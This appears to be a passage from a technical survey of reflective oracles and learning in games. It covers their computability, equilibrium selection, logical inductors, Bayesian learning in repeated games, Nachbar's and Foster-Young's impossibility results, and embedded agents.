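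Wyeth and colleagues add that the players act optimally even after histories they themselves would reach with probability 0, and conclude that the equilibrium is subgame perfect. A small entry game shows why subgame perfection is a stronger condition than Nash equilibrium. Player 1 can stay out of a market or enter it. If player 1 enters, player 2 sees this and either fights or yields.

| Outcome | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
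|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 1/2 | 1 |
| Player 1 enters, player 2 yields | 1 | 1/2 |
| Player 1 enters, player 2 fights | 0 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would fight. The threat doesn't lower player 2's payoff, because player 2 never has to carry it out. But if player 1 did enter, player 2 would do better to yield. With a reflective oracle, player 2 compares the two actions after entry. If action 1 is to fight, the queried probability is (0 − 1/2 + 1)/2 = 1/4, so the oracle returns 0 and player 2 yields. Player 1's query takes this into account, and since entering earns 1 instead of 1/2, player 1 enters.

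The claim that play is optimal after every history is less secure when players cannot see all past actions. Suppose player 1 has two ways of entering, player 2 sees only that player 1 has entered, and player 2's best reply depends on which way player 1 chose. If player 1 enters with probability 0, the probability of each way, given entry, is 0 divided by 0. Wyeth and colleagues define an environment only by its probabilities after histories with positive probability, so their definition does not determine what player 2 should expect. Subgame perfection does not constrain player 2 here either, because a subgame must start from a position that the player about to move can identify. Economists use stronger notions of equilibrium for such games, which include the players' beliefs after unexpected events. To establish one of these, the proof would need an additional rule for those beliefs. The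 problem does not arise when every player sees all past actions, because the other players' programs directly give the probabilities of their next actions, even after a history with probability 0.

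## What does a reflective oracle cost?

Machines with access to a reflective oracle can play exact equilibria, but no machine can compute the oracle's answers. An algorithm can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but it never determines how close its approximation is. The players must also share one oracle, and its answers determine which equilibrium they play.

### Why no machine can replace the oracle

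Suppose that a program could compute a reflective oracle's answers. For any query, it could approximate the probability that the oracle returns 1, to any precision. A programmer could then write a machine T that does the following:

1. T obtains its own text.
2. T computes, to within 1/3, the probability x that the oracle returns 1 to the query (T, 1/2).
3. If the result is above 1/2, T outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1.

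T never calls the oracle or flips a coin, so it always gives the same output. If that output is 1, the oracle must always return 1, so x = 1. But then the approximation is at least 2/3, and T outputs 0. If the output is 0, the oracle must always return 0, the approximation is at most 1/3, and T outputs 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no reflective oracle is computable.

The liar machine causes no such contradiction because it receives a single answer, 0 or 1, which may be random. T instead computes the answer's probability and gives a definite output even when that probability is 1/2.

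The sets A and B from the Prisoner's Dilemma test give a second proof. Let machine M_t run program t on its own number, then output 0 if the result is 0 and 1 if it is anything else. If program t stops, a reflective oracle must return M_t's output every time it receives the query (M_t, 1/2). A machine that could approximate the oracle's probabilities to within 1/4 could therefore separate A from B, which no machine can do.

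### A search that converges

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds tables of answers in stages. At stage k, a table gives each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such tables, which is 25 at stage 2 and 729 at stage 3.

The algorithm tests a table by running the machines in those k queries for at most k steps each, through every possible sequence of coin flips. When a machine calls the oracle, the algorithm returns each answer with the table's probability minus a small margin, and abandons the run with the remaining probability. It also abandons runs that need more than k steps or use a query not yet in the table. The computed output probabilities are therefore never higher than the true ones under any oracle that the table approximates.

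A table fails if some machine M already outputs 1 with probability above p, but the table's answer to (M, p) is not 1. It also fails if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, but the answer is not 0. The algorithm then searches as follows:

1. It starts with a table for stage 1.
2. It looks for a table at the next stage that passes the test and changes the old answers only slightly, by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ when moving from stage k to stage k + 1.
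3. If there is one, it continues from there. If there is none, it goes back a stage and tries another table.

For example, suppose the liar machine L takes ten steps and its query (L, 1/2) is first in the list. Before stage 10, every answer to this query passes the test, so the search may have settled on 0. At stage 10, the margin is 1/1024, and only the answers 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass. The search allows only small changes, which cannot lead from 0 at stage 2 to any of these answers, so it must return to the earliest tables.

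The search never runs out of tables because a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a sequence of tables that all pass. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can reject tables at that stage only finitely many times. It eventually settles on a final table for stage 1, then for stage 2, and so on. The changes between final tables at least halve at every stage, so the answers converge.

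Their limit is a reflective oracle. If a machine M outputs 1 with probability above p, some stage runs M long enough to show this, and from that stage on the answer to (M, p) must be 1. The same reasoning applies to outputs of 0.

Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. The algorithm is explicit, but the proof that it can always continue relies on the earlier, non-constructive existence theorem. Wyeth and colleagues extended the result to machines with any finite number of outputs. Their tables must also allow output probabilities that add up to 1, so that the oracle can supply a mixed strategy over more than two actions.

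### Acting before the search has settled

So every computable game has an equilibrium in limit-computable strategies, as Leike and colleagues note. But a player has to act at some point, and it can't tell from the search whether an answer is final. No algorithm can calculate, for every query, how many stages are enough for a given precision, because such an algorithm would make the oracle computable.

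An early answer can be completely wrong. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies faces a program that runs a calculation for a billion steps and then plays heads. Until the search reaches a stage that runs this program to the end, the test cannot rule out a table on which player 1 plays tails and loses. The search is also impractically slow, with about 10³⁰ possible tables at stage 10 alone.

In some games, however, the players can bound the error. In Matching Pennies, for example, if both players use the oracle, each player's comparison program is short. Once the tables include both queries and the test runs both programs to the end, every table that passes gives each player a probability of heads that differs from 1/2 by at most the margin. The players can then stop and play an approximate equilibrium. They can't rely on this method when nobody can bound a program's running time in advance.

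### Reflective oracles that no search can reach

Other reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, because the definition leaves some answers free. Let N₁, N₂, N₃, … be programs that loop forever, each with its own number written into its text. A reflective oracle may treat each of them as if it output 0 or as if it output 1. We can therefore choose any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, including one that is not limit-computable, and fix the oracle's answers about each Nᵢ to match the i-th digit. By the stronger form of the existence theorem, some oracle gives these answers and is reflective on all other queries.

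A machine with this oracle can compute the whole sequence. There are only countably many programs, so only countably many sequences are limit-computable, but there are uncountably many sequences. Some reflective oracles therefore encode a sequence that is not limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them.

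A reflective oracle can also store the answers to the halting problem, with the i-th digit set to 1 if program i stops on input i. This sequence is limit-computable, but the oracle that stores it is not. If it were, a machine with the oracle could use the stored digits to find out when the approximations to any of the oracle's answers had stopped changing by more than a small amount. It could compute the oracle's answer about itself to within 1/3 and do the opposite, as T did. Leike and colleagues use this argument to show that reflective oracles cannot in general serve as halting oracles.

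Players therefore cannot rely on a reflective oracle to provide any particular uncomputable sequence unless they specify which oracle they have. Every computable distribution is available with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distribution is available with all of them.

### One oracle for all the players

The freedom in the definition matters most when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two players want to meet. Each gets 1 if both go to the harbour, 1/2 if both go to the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 go to the harbour. The harbour earns player 1 q and the station earns (1 − q)/2, so player 1's comparison program outputs 1 with probability

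(q − (1 − q)/2 + 1) / 2 = (3q + 1)/4.

This is above 1/2 when q is above 1/3. Player 2's query is the same with p in place of q, which leaves three possibilities:

| What the oracle returns to both players | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always "harbour" | 1 |
| Always "station" | 1/2 |
| "Harbour" with probability 1/3 | 1/3 |

Nothing in the players' programs favours the first row, so two players who both prefer the harbour can end up with a third of what it would earn them.

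If the players use the limit-computable oracle, the design of the search can determine whether they choose the station or the harbour. For example, if their two queries come first in the list, a search that always tries the lowest answers first leads them to choose the station, and one that tries the highest first leads them to choose the harbour.

The players could insist on a cooperative oracle, which is a reflective oracle that never selects an outcome when another available outcome is better for everyone. This would rule out the station, but it would not choose between the two pure-strategy equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes, since each is better for one player. Such an oracle also depends on a list of the players' payoffs, which may be impossible to infer from their programs. For example, a program that always goes to the station behaves the same way whatever its owner's payoffs are.

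Suppose the players have different oracles. Player 1's oracle returns "harbour" for both queries, and player 2's returns "station" for both. Each oracle is reflective, but the players go to different places and get 0. Player 1's oracle correctly describes what player 2's program would do if it used player 1's oracle, but that program uses player 2's oracle.

In a game with only one equilibrium, such as Matching Pennies, the players don't need to share an oracle, because every reflective oracle must assign each of them the same equilibrium strategy as any other oracle would. In other games, the theorem that these players reach an equilibrium depends on a common oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or different parts of a single mind.

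Two machines could try to share an oracle by running the same search. They would have to agree on the order of the queries, the order in which to try the tables, and when to stop. If one stops at stage 1,000 and the other at stage 2,000, the search may have backtracked in between and moved to a different equilibrium.

### Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, players who use Fallenstein and colleagues' comparison program defect no matter which reflective oracle they have, so a better choice among equilibria does not help.

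The problem comes from the comparison, which holds the opponent's program fixed, and not from the oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether its opponent cooperates with probability above 1/2, then cooperate if the answer is 1 and defect if it is 0. When two copies of this program meet, an oracle can consistently return 1 to both, return 0 to both, or flip a fair coin for each. The copies can therefore cooperate, but whether they do again depends on which oracle they have, whereas two FairBots, which search for proofs, always cooperate.

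### Oracles with a time limit

The proofs that reflective oracles are uncomputable use machines with no limit on their running time. Suppose instead that the oracle only has to be right about machines that stop within C steps, and that these machines may call the same oracle. In C steps, a machine can make at most C calls, each with a query of at most C symbols, so only finitely many queries matter.

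Fallenstein and colleagues convert this finite case into a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers. The game's payoffs are rational, so an algorithm can compute an equilibrium, and the time-bounded oracle is therefore computable. Machine T is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to solve the whole game to compute the oracle's answer about itself, and it would exceed its C steps long before finishing.

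The game is enormous even for small limits. There are about two million queries of up to 20 binary digits. If each machine makes up to 20 calls, the construction needs 41 players for every query, or about 86 million in total.

A machine must also be able to query the oracle only about machines whose time limits are no larger than its own. Suppose instead that a machine's limit grew with its input n, for example as a polynomial in n. A program could then simulate another machine for n steps and, if it had not stopped, query the oracle about itself with the input 2ⁿ, which takes only about n steps to write in binary. Starting from n = 10, the next input is 1,024, and the one after that has 309 decimal digits. Such a chain could simulate any halting program until it stopped, so the oracle would again separate A from B and could not be computable.

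Even with this restriction, the oracle is powerful. Suppose a player wants to know whether some assignment of true and false to 20 variables satisfies a given formula. A short program can pick an assignment at random and output 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. The probability of a 1 is either 0 or at least 1/2²⁰, so one query with the threshold 1/2²¹ gives the answer. Problems like this, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, make up the class NP.

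The oracle can also carry out very long calculations that need little memory. A program runs the calculation for a few steps, records the contents of the memory, and queries the oracle about a copy of itself that continues from there. Each program in the chain is short and fast. The last one outputs the result, and the oracle must return it to each earlier program in turn, back to the first. A player with a short running time can therefore use the result of a calculation with exponentially many steps.

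The existing arguments for these abilities are informal sketches, and they give only a lower bound on what the oracle can do. A player also loses the guarantee of a best response if its comparison program takes more than C steps, which can happen when the opponents' programs are slow. The oracle may then return either action, however much worse one of them is.

The known difficulty of computing equilibria also applies to the finite case. A two-player game with ten actions each needs at most 90 queries, because each player has 45 pairs of actions to compare. Any method that closely approximated a reflective oracle's answers to these queries would also find an approximate equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard if the permitted error shrinks as the number of actions grows. An oracle for every query up to a given length is even harder to compute, because it also solves every NP problem of a suitable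 size. Without a time limit, the oracle is uncomputable.

### Betting on logical facts

Machines with limited time may also be uncertain about facts that follow from information they already have, such as the output of a slow program. Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They must set these probabilities so that no efficient program betting at the corresponding odds can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount.

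A time-bounded reflective oracle allows a direct construction of such odds. On each day t, the inductor is a coin-flipping program that outputs a list of truth values for the first so many statements:

1. With probability 1/2ᵗ⁺³, it outputs a completely random list.
2. Otherwise, it picks a betting program at random and runs it to find which statement S it bets on.
3. It then outputs a list drawn from the inductor's own distribution, restricted to lists in which S is true.

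The last step is circular, and the oracle supplies probabilities that make it consistent. If the inductor gives S a probability of 1/4, a bet of 1 on S pays 4 when S is true.

Suppose the only betting program bets on S if the oracle's answer puts the probability of S below 0.7, and against S if the answer puts it above. If the probability were below 0.7, the program would always bet on S, and step 3 would raise the probability almost to 1. If it were above 0.7, the program would always bet against S, and the probability would fall almost to 0. So the inductor must give S a probability of exactly 0.7, and the oracle randomizes its answer, as it does for the liar machine.

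No betting program can exploit the inductor. The proof combines all the programs into one bettor, weighting each by its chance of being picked. The inductor's distribution is almost the same as this combined bettor's, so the bettor can gain at most about 1/2ᵗ on day t, and at most 1 in total. Each program makes up a fixed share of the combined bettor, so if one program made unlimited gains while the others' losses were limited, the combined bettor would make unlimited gains too. To limit those losses, the construction gives each program a budget and stops it from betting when the budget might run out.

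The time limit the oracle needs grows only polynomially with the day, the number of statements and the betting programs' own time limit. The inductor is therefore computable, but calculating the oracle's answers still requires solving the enormous game.

Kusum obtains a related guarantee with an unrestricted reflective oracle. A predictor gives a probability for each digit of an infinite sequence and sees each digit before predicting the next. Its score for a digit is the logarithm of the probability it gave that digit. A predictor that uses the oracle can do almost as well as every rival that a machine with the same oracle can run. For each rival, there is a fixed limit on how far the rival's total score can ever get ahead.

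This makes the predictor well calibrated on every sequence. Suppose it gave a probability of 0.7 to infinitely many digits being 1, but only 60% of those digits were. A rival predictor could replace each 0.7 with 0.6 and copy every other prediction. It would gain about 0.023 per changed prediction on average, or about 23 over a thousand of them, and its total gain would eventually pass any fixed limit. The rival is easy to compute from the predictor's own probabilities, so it is among the oracle's machines, and the predictor therefore cannot make this error. Logical inductors have a harder task, because a statement's truth value may become known only long after the prediction.

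Kusum also explains why a stronger deterministic oracle would not work instead. For any such oracle, the best predictor for the hypotheses it makes available is only limit-computable with that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute this predictor, but it also makes more hypotheses available, and it cannot compute the best predictor for those. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because the machines that use it include the best predictor for those same machines.

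## Can players who do not know each other's strategies learn to play an equilibrium?

The players who used a reflective oracle to reach an equilibrium in games with many rounds had each other's programs. Without those programs, a player has to start with beliefs about how the others will play and revise those beliefs as it watches them play. At first, such a player has no particular reason to choose an equilibrium strategy. Wyeth and colleagues note that if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock, a player might naturally choose paper instead of giving each action probability 1/3. But the players could still reach an equilibrium later, once they have learned to predict each other.

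### What a grain of truth achieves

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studied this idea in infinitely repeated games. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action, and starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the others' strategies. Each player chooses a strategy that maximizes its expected discounted payoff given that belief. As the game goes on, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of strategies that predicted the observed actions better than the alternatives did. Such players are called Bayesian.

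Kalai and Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use, the players eventually predict the future course of play accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Beliefs are compatible if every event that has positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's belief. A simple way to meet this condition is for each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies.

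For example, suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies gives probability 0.999 to an opponent who flips a fair coin every round and 0.001 to one who always plays heads. If the opponent in fact always plays heads, each round doubles the odds in favour of "always heads". After 10 rounds the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after 20 rounds the true one has a probability of about 99.9%.

A grain of truth also limits the total error when the opponent randomizes. If the player's prior assigns probability c to the true strategy, then the player's forecasts assign the sequence of observed actions at least c times its true probability. With two actions, each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more lowers the natural logarithm of the ratio of forecast to true probability by at least 0.02 on average, and the total drop cannot exceed ln(1/c). For c = 1/1000 this limit is about 6.9, so the player makes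 at most 345 such forecasts on average, however long the game lasts.

The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* points out that the theorem only shows that play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game, which need not repeat the same one-round equilibrium. With patient players, there may be a great many such equilibria. The players also learn only what happens along the actual path of play. Suppose two players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperate. Each believes with probability 0.99 that the other would punish a defection forever, but in fact neither would. Cooperating is optimal given these beliefs if the players are patient, and since neither ever defects, neither discovers the mistake. Their strategies are not in equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that some equilibrium produces the same play, in this case the one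 in which both really would punish.

The game also has to be infinite. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that in long but finite games the same condition does not imply approximate Nash play.

### Grim triggers in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A player's belief must contain the strategy its opponent chooses, and the opponent chooses that strategy as a best response to its own belief. To solve this grain-of-truth problem, one needs a fairly broad class of strategies in which players who hold beliefs over that class can also find their own best responses.

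Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example, which Wyeth and colleagues work through. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let the strategy g_t cooperate through round t and defect from then on, and let g_∞ never defect first. Each of these strategies is a grim trigger, meaning that it defects forever once either player has defected.

Suppose a player is certain that its opponent uses one of these strategies. After any defection, it expects the opponent to keep defecting, so its best response is to defect too. Before that, it only has to decide when to defect first, so whatever it believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, some g_t is a best response.

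With the earlier payoffs (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator) and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the player gives almost all of its probability to g_9 and g_∞. Seen from round 9, with no defection so far, its options are worth:

| When the player first defects | 95% on g_9, 5% on g_∞ | 80% on g_9, 20% on g_∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
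| Round 10 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Never | 1.20 | 1.49 |

The more pessimistic player chooses g_8 and defects one round before it expects the opponent to. The more optimistic player chooses g_∞. If both players are pessimistic, they defect from round 9 onwards, and if both are optimistic, they cooperate forever. Either way, the players eventually predict each other correctly and follow an equilibrium path, as long as their beliefs give some weight to every g_t.

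This class works because its members suit one particular game. A player who considers only grim triggers has ruled out an opponent who forgives, alternates or flips coins. Players cannot consider every possible strategy either, because there are uncountably many and no belief can give each of them positive probability. Nachbar shows that every forecasting method fails against some opponent. In a game with two actions, the opponent can always play the action that the forecast gives the lower probability, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

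### Prediction against optimization

Nachbar's 1997 paper shows that a class between these two extremes can also fail. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies thinks the other may be using any of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin flip in every round. Each player can learn to predict any of the three. But none of them is a best response for a player who gives all three some weight, because such a player should take advantage of an opponent who seems likely to play heads forever, and that requires reacting to the opponent's past moves, which none of the three strategies does.

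One optimal strategy for player 1 is to choose either side in round 1 and then always play the side player 2 showed in that round. One for player 2 is to choose either side in round 1 and then always play the opposite of what player 1 showed in that round. Suppose both show heads in round 1. From round 2 on, player 1 always plays heads and player 2 always plays tails. Once player 1 has seen both heads and tails, it concludes that player 2 is flipping a fair coin. It keeps forecasting heads with probability 1/2 and loses every round after the first.

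Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2005, shows that the conflict is general. For a large class of games, no beliefs and no sets of strategies meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other's play.
- **Diversity.** The sets include simple variations on their members. If one player's set contains a strategy, the other's contains a version that does the same calculation and then relabels the resulting action. For every strategy that randomizes, there is also a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
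- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a best response to that player's belief, or at least strategies that come as close to one as required after every history the player considers possible.

In the proof, each strategy has what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Let s be a deterministic strategy for player 1 in Matching Pennies. Its twin is a strategy for player 2 that performs the same calculation on the same history and then plays the opposite side. By diversity, the twin is in player 2's set, so player 1 would learn to predict it. Player 1 would then foresee that s would lose almost every round, while a fair coin would win half of them. An optimal strategy would deviate from s at that point, so s is not a best response to player 1's belief. This holds even if player 2 is using some other strategy, because player 1's belief has to allow for the twin.

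The argument also covers randomizing strategies. If a randomizing strategy is an exact best response, so is any deterministic strategy that picks only from the actions it might play. The set contains such a deterministic strategy by diversity, and its twin shows that it is not optimal, so the randomizing strategy is not optimal either. The 2003 paper extends this reasoning to approximate best responses.

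The theorem applies at any level of patience if a player who commits to a fixed action gets less than the minimax payoff when the opponent responds as harmfully as possible. In Matching Pennies, the committed player gets 0 and the minimax payoff is 1/2. If the players are sufficiently impatient, the theorem applies whenever neither has an action that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is such an action for an impatient player, who can therefore always defect without predicting anything.

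For computable players, the natural set to consider is all computable strategies. This set meets the diversity condition, and a player can learn to predict every strategy in it by giving each one positive weight in its belief. By Nachbar's theorem, no computable strategy is then a best response to that belief, or even within ε of the best response for small enough ε. The earlier result that a machine can come within ε of the best response to any single computable strategy in a discounted game does not apply, because the belief is uncomputable. To work with it, a machine would need a list of programs that includes every computable strategy and leaves out programs that fail to choose an action, but diagonalization shows that no machine can generate such a list.

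If the machine's belief is computable, the machine can compute nearly optimal replies, but the belief leaves out some computable strategies, possibly including its opponent's. The same problem arises when the belief covers a smaller set of strategies. For example, a player who believes that its opponent remembers only the last k rounds generally needs a longer memory to respond optimally, so its own strategy falls outside the set it considers.

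These results do not rule out learning. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning models, each player expects the opponent to repeat past frequencies. In Matching Pennies, this amounts to believing that the opponent plays heads with some fixed, unknown probability, although neither player does. The frequencies of heads and tails still converge to 1/2, but the sequence of moves is typically deterministic and may contain patterns that neither player notices. *Belief Learning* adds that in many games variants of fictitious play converge to equilibrium even though the players' beliefs are inconsistent in Nachbar's sense.

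Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the learnability condition is stronger than convergence requires. The players need to learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Norman shows that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

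### Payoffs that only one player knows

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' prior beliefs. It assumes instead that players do not know each other's payoffs. In its version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner a prize that depends on the coins. Player 1 wins an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails, and player 2 wins a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

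Suppose the players care only about the current round. Let the ice cream be worth x to player 1 and the milk shake y, with 0 for losing. If player 1 expects heads with probability q, then heads earns qx and tails earns (1 − q)y. Player 1 randomizes only if these are exactly equal, which requires

x/y = (1 − q)/q.

Player 1's forecast q depends on the history of play but not on player 1's own tastes, because player 2 does not know them and can react only to what player 1 does. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, so there are at most that many forecasts. If nature picks the tastes at random from a continuous range, the probability that x/y exactly fits one of these forecasts is 0. The number of histories is finite in every round, so with probability 1 neither player ever randomizes.

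But if both players choose a definite side in Matching Pennies, then in each round at least one of them has predicted the other's choice incorrectly, as with the deterministic programs.

Foster and Young extend the argument to patient players. They take any two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, and add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. If the amounts come from a narrow enough continuous range, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any learning rule based on observed actions.

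Play may look more like equilibrium to an outside observer. *Belief Learning* explains that each player's choice can look random to someone who knows how players with different tastes behave but does not know this player's tastes. The negative result requires exact optimization, because a player who tolerates a small loss may randomize near a tie. It also requires a continuous range of possible payoffs. If the actual payoffs of Matching Pennies had positive probability from the start, players who responded optimally and learned to predict each other would come to randomize equally between heads and tails.

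### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Machines that share a reflective oracle can hold beliefs over a class that includes every computable strategy and still find best responses within it. The class consists of all strategies that a machine with the oracle can play. The ordinary computable strategies could not be listed because some programs never choose an action after certain histories. The oracle assigns action probabilities to all programs, even those that never stop, so a list of all programs is also a list of all strategies in the class.

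Suppose a player gives the k-th program on the list a prior probability of 1/2ᵏ. The resulting mixture forecasts an opponent's next action by averaging the programs' forecasts, weighted by each program's probability given the history so far. A machine with the oracle can approximate each program's forecast by repeated halving. Programs far down the list have very little total weight, so the machine can approximate the average as well. It can then choose actions with those probabilities, so the mixture is itself a strategy in the class.

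Wyeth and colleagues call such a mixture dominant, meaning that for every strategy in the class there is a constant c > 0 such that the mixture gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that the strategy gives it. The term does not mean here that the mixture earns the most. This bound is enough for a player to learn to predict every strategy in the class.

They also allow priors that favour short programs. A machine may be able to approximate the weights of these priors only from below, and the weights may add up to less than 1. Forecasting requires dividing by the probability of the history so far, and an approximation from below is not enough for that. They solve this with a program that obtains its own text and uses the oracle to estimate the probability it has itself given to the history. The program divides by this estimate, and the oracle supplies any probability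 missing from the forecast.

The oracle's random answers let the mixture predict its own class despite diagonalization. Suppose strategy d queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives heads a probability above 1/2, then plays the side that is less likely according to the answer. Since d is in the class, the mixture must learn to predict it. Whenever the mixture's forecast for heads is not exactly 1/2, d is certain to play the side with the lower forecast probability. The ratio of the mixture's probability for the history to its true probability then falls by more than half. If the mixture's constant for d is 1/1000, this can happen in fewer than 10 rounds on average. In every other round, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers d's query at random. An ordinary computable forecast would fail, because d could calculate it, follow a fixed rule at ties and make the forecast wrong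 every time.

### Convergence in known games

Suppose each player in a computable repeated game uses this mixture as its belief about each opponent. The oracle can approximate the environment the player expects to face, so the player has an exact best response in the class, as in the earlier result on games with many rounds. Every other player's mixture gives that response some weight. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth, even though no player started with any knowledge of the others' programs.

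Wyeth and colleagues combine this with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that, for every ε > 0, the players' behaviour eventually stays within ε of the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium, with probability 1. "Within ε" means that, with high probability, the chances of future events are close to those in the equilibrium. The players need to know their own payoffs, but not their opponents' payoffs or even that their opponents are Bayesian. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round eventually play heads and tails with probabilities close to 1/2.

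The players in the theorem can end up randomizing because they use the oracle to choose between tied actions, and its choices may be random. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but the class may not contain one.

This is also how the theorem avoids Nachbar's result. The oracle's class satisfies learnability and consistency, and it contains every computable relabelling of its strategies. It fails the part of the diversity condition that requires a deterministic counterpart for each randomizing strategy. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle whether program t is more likely to choose action 1 than action 0, then chooses the action reported as less likely. If program t is a deterministic strategy, the constructed strategy is certain to choose a different action in round t. So every deterministic strategy in the class eventually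 picks an action to which the constructed strategy gives probability 0.

A machine with the oracle cannot always tell whether a strategy is randomizing or making a definite choice, for the same reason that it cannot confirm a tie. A counterpart therefore cannot always follow the rule "whenever the original strategy randomizes, play heads". An evil twin is also less dangerous here because its own call to the oracle may return a different answer from player 1's.

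Foster and Young's result does not apply because the payoffs have to be computable. There are only countably many computable payoffs, and countably many histories, so the forecasts made after different histories can produce exact ties for all computable payoffs. Almost every number in a continuous range is uncomputable, and no countable set of forecasts can produce ties for almost all such numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the mixture enough to create the ties, because it determines how to complete the forecasts of programs that never stop. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible for a countable set of games if the players share an oracle. It does not refute Foster and Young's claim about payoffs drawn from a continuum.

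### When the players do not know the game

In a repeated game with known payoffs, a player never has to experiment to learn what an outcome is worth. Wyeth and colleagues also study players who do not know the rules of their game, which never ends and need not be a repeated game. These players consider every environment that a machine with the oracle can simulate, and may not even know that other players exist.

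A Bayesian player can get stuck in such a game because exploring seems too dangerous. Suppose a player earns 1/2 per round where it is, and can go through a door but never return. It assigns probability 0.4 to earning 1 per round behind the door, and 0.6 to earning nothing. The door's expected value is 0.4 per round, so the player never opens it. If the door leads to the higher payoff, the player's belief contains a grain of truth and its forecasts are accurate along the path it follows, but it forever earns half of what it could.

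Thompson sampling avoids this by exploring at random. The player follows these steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, with the probabilities it currently gives them.
2. It follows an optimal strategy for that environment for a number of rounds.
3. It updates its probabilities and draws again.

In the example, the player opens the door if it draws the favourable environment, which happens with probability 0.4. This probability stays the same at each draw until the player opens the door, so the player eventually opens it with probability 1.

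Step 2 has to last long enough for the player to benefit from the chosen strategy. Wyeth and colleagues set its length so that the rounds after it carry only a small share of the remaining discounted weight, and they let that share shrink towards 0 as the game goes on. With a discount factor of 0.9, step 2 must last 66 rounds to bring the share below 0.1%.

If the prior weights are computable and add up to 1, a machine with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling, so the strategy belongs to the class that the other players consider possible. For every ε > 0, the probability that each player is using an ε-best response tends to 1 as the game continues. With a suitable oracle, these strategies are limit-computable.

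Wyeth and colleagues have no such theorem for purely Bayesian players in unknown games, and they cite an earlier result that Bayesian players need not become optimal even in the long run when the class of environments is too general. Players who use Thompson sampling, however, sometimes act against their own expected interests. The guarantee also compares a strategy only with what is still achievable. If the door leads to a payoff of 0 forever, a player who has gone through it counts as playing optimally, because no action there could earn more.

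### Players that also predict themselves

A player may also be uncertain about its own future actions. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI, which chooses the action that looks best assuming its later actions will follow its current model of itself, rather than planning a whole course of action. They assumed that the agent's strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers when modeling itself, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's class meets this requirement.

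Meulemans and colleagues develop self-prediction into a theory of "embedded Bayesian agents". In Kalai and Lehrer's model, an agent has beliefs about an environment that contains the other players. An embedded agent has beliefs about a universe that also contains itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else, and what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others. Such inferences are reasonable when agents have a common origin, such as two AI systems built from the same base model, or have independently arrived at similar solutions to a task.

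This changes what counts as a best response. Suppose an agent in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma believes that a similar agent will make the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. If it cooperates, it expects a payoff of 3r. If it defects, it expects r + 4(1 − r), or 4 − 3r. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate when r is above 2/3. A player in a Nash equilibrium treats the other's action as fixed and defects whatever r is.

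Meulemans and colleagues therefore define two new solution concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, their counterpart to the Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response given the actual similarities between the agents.

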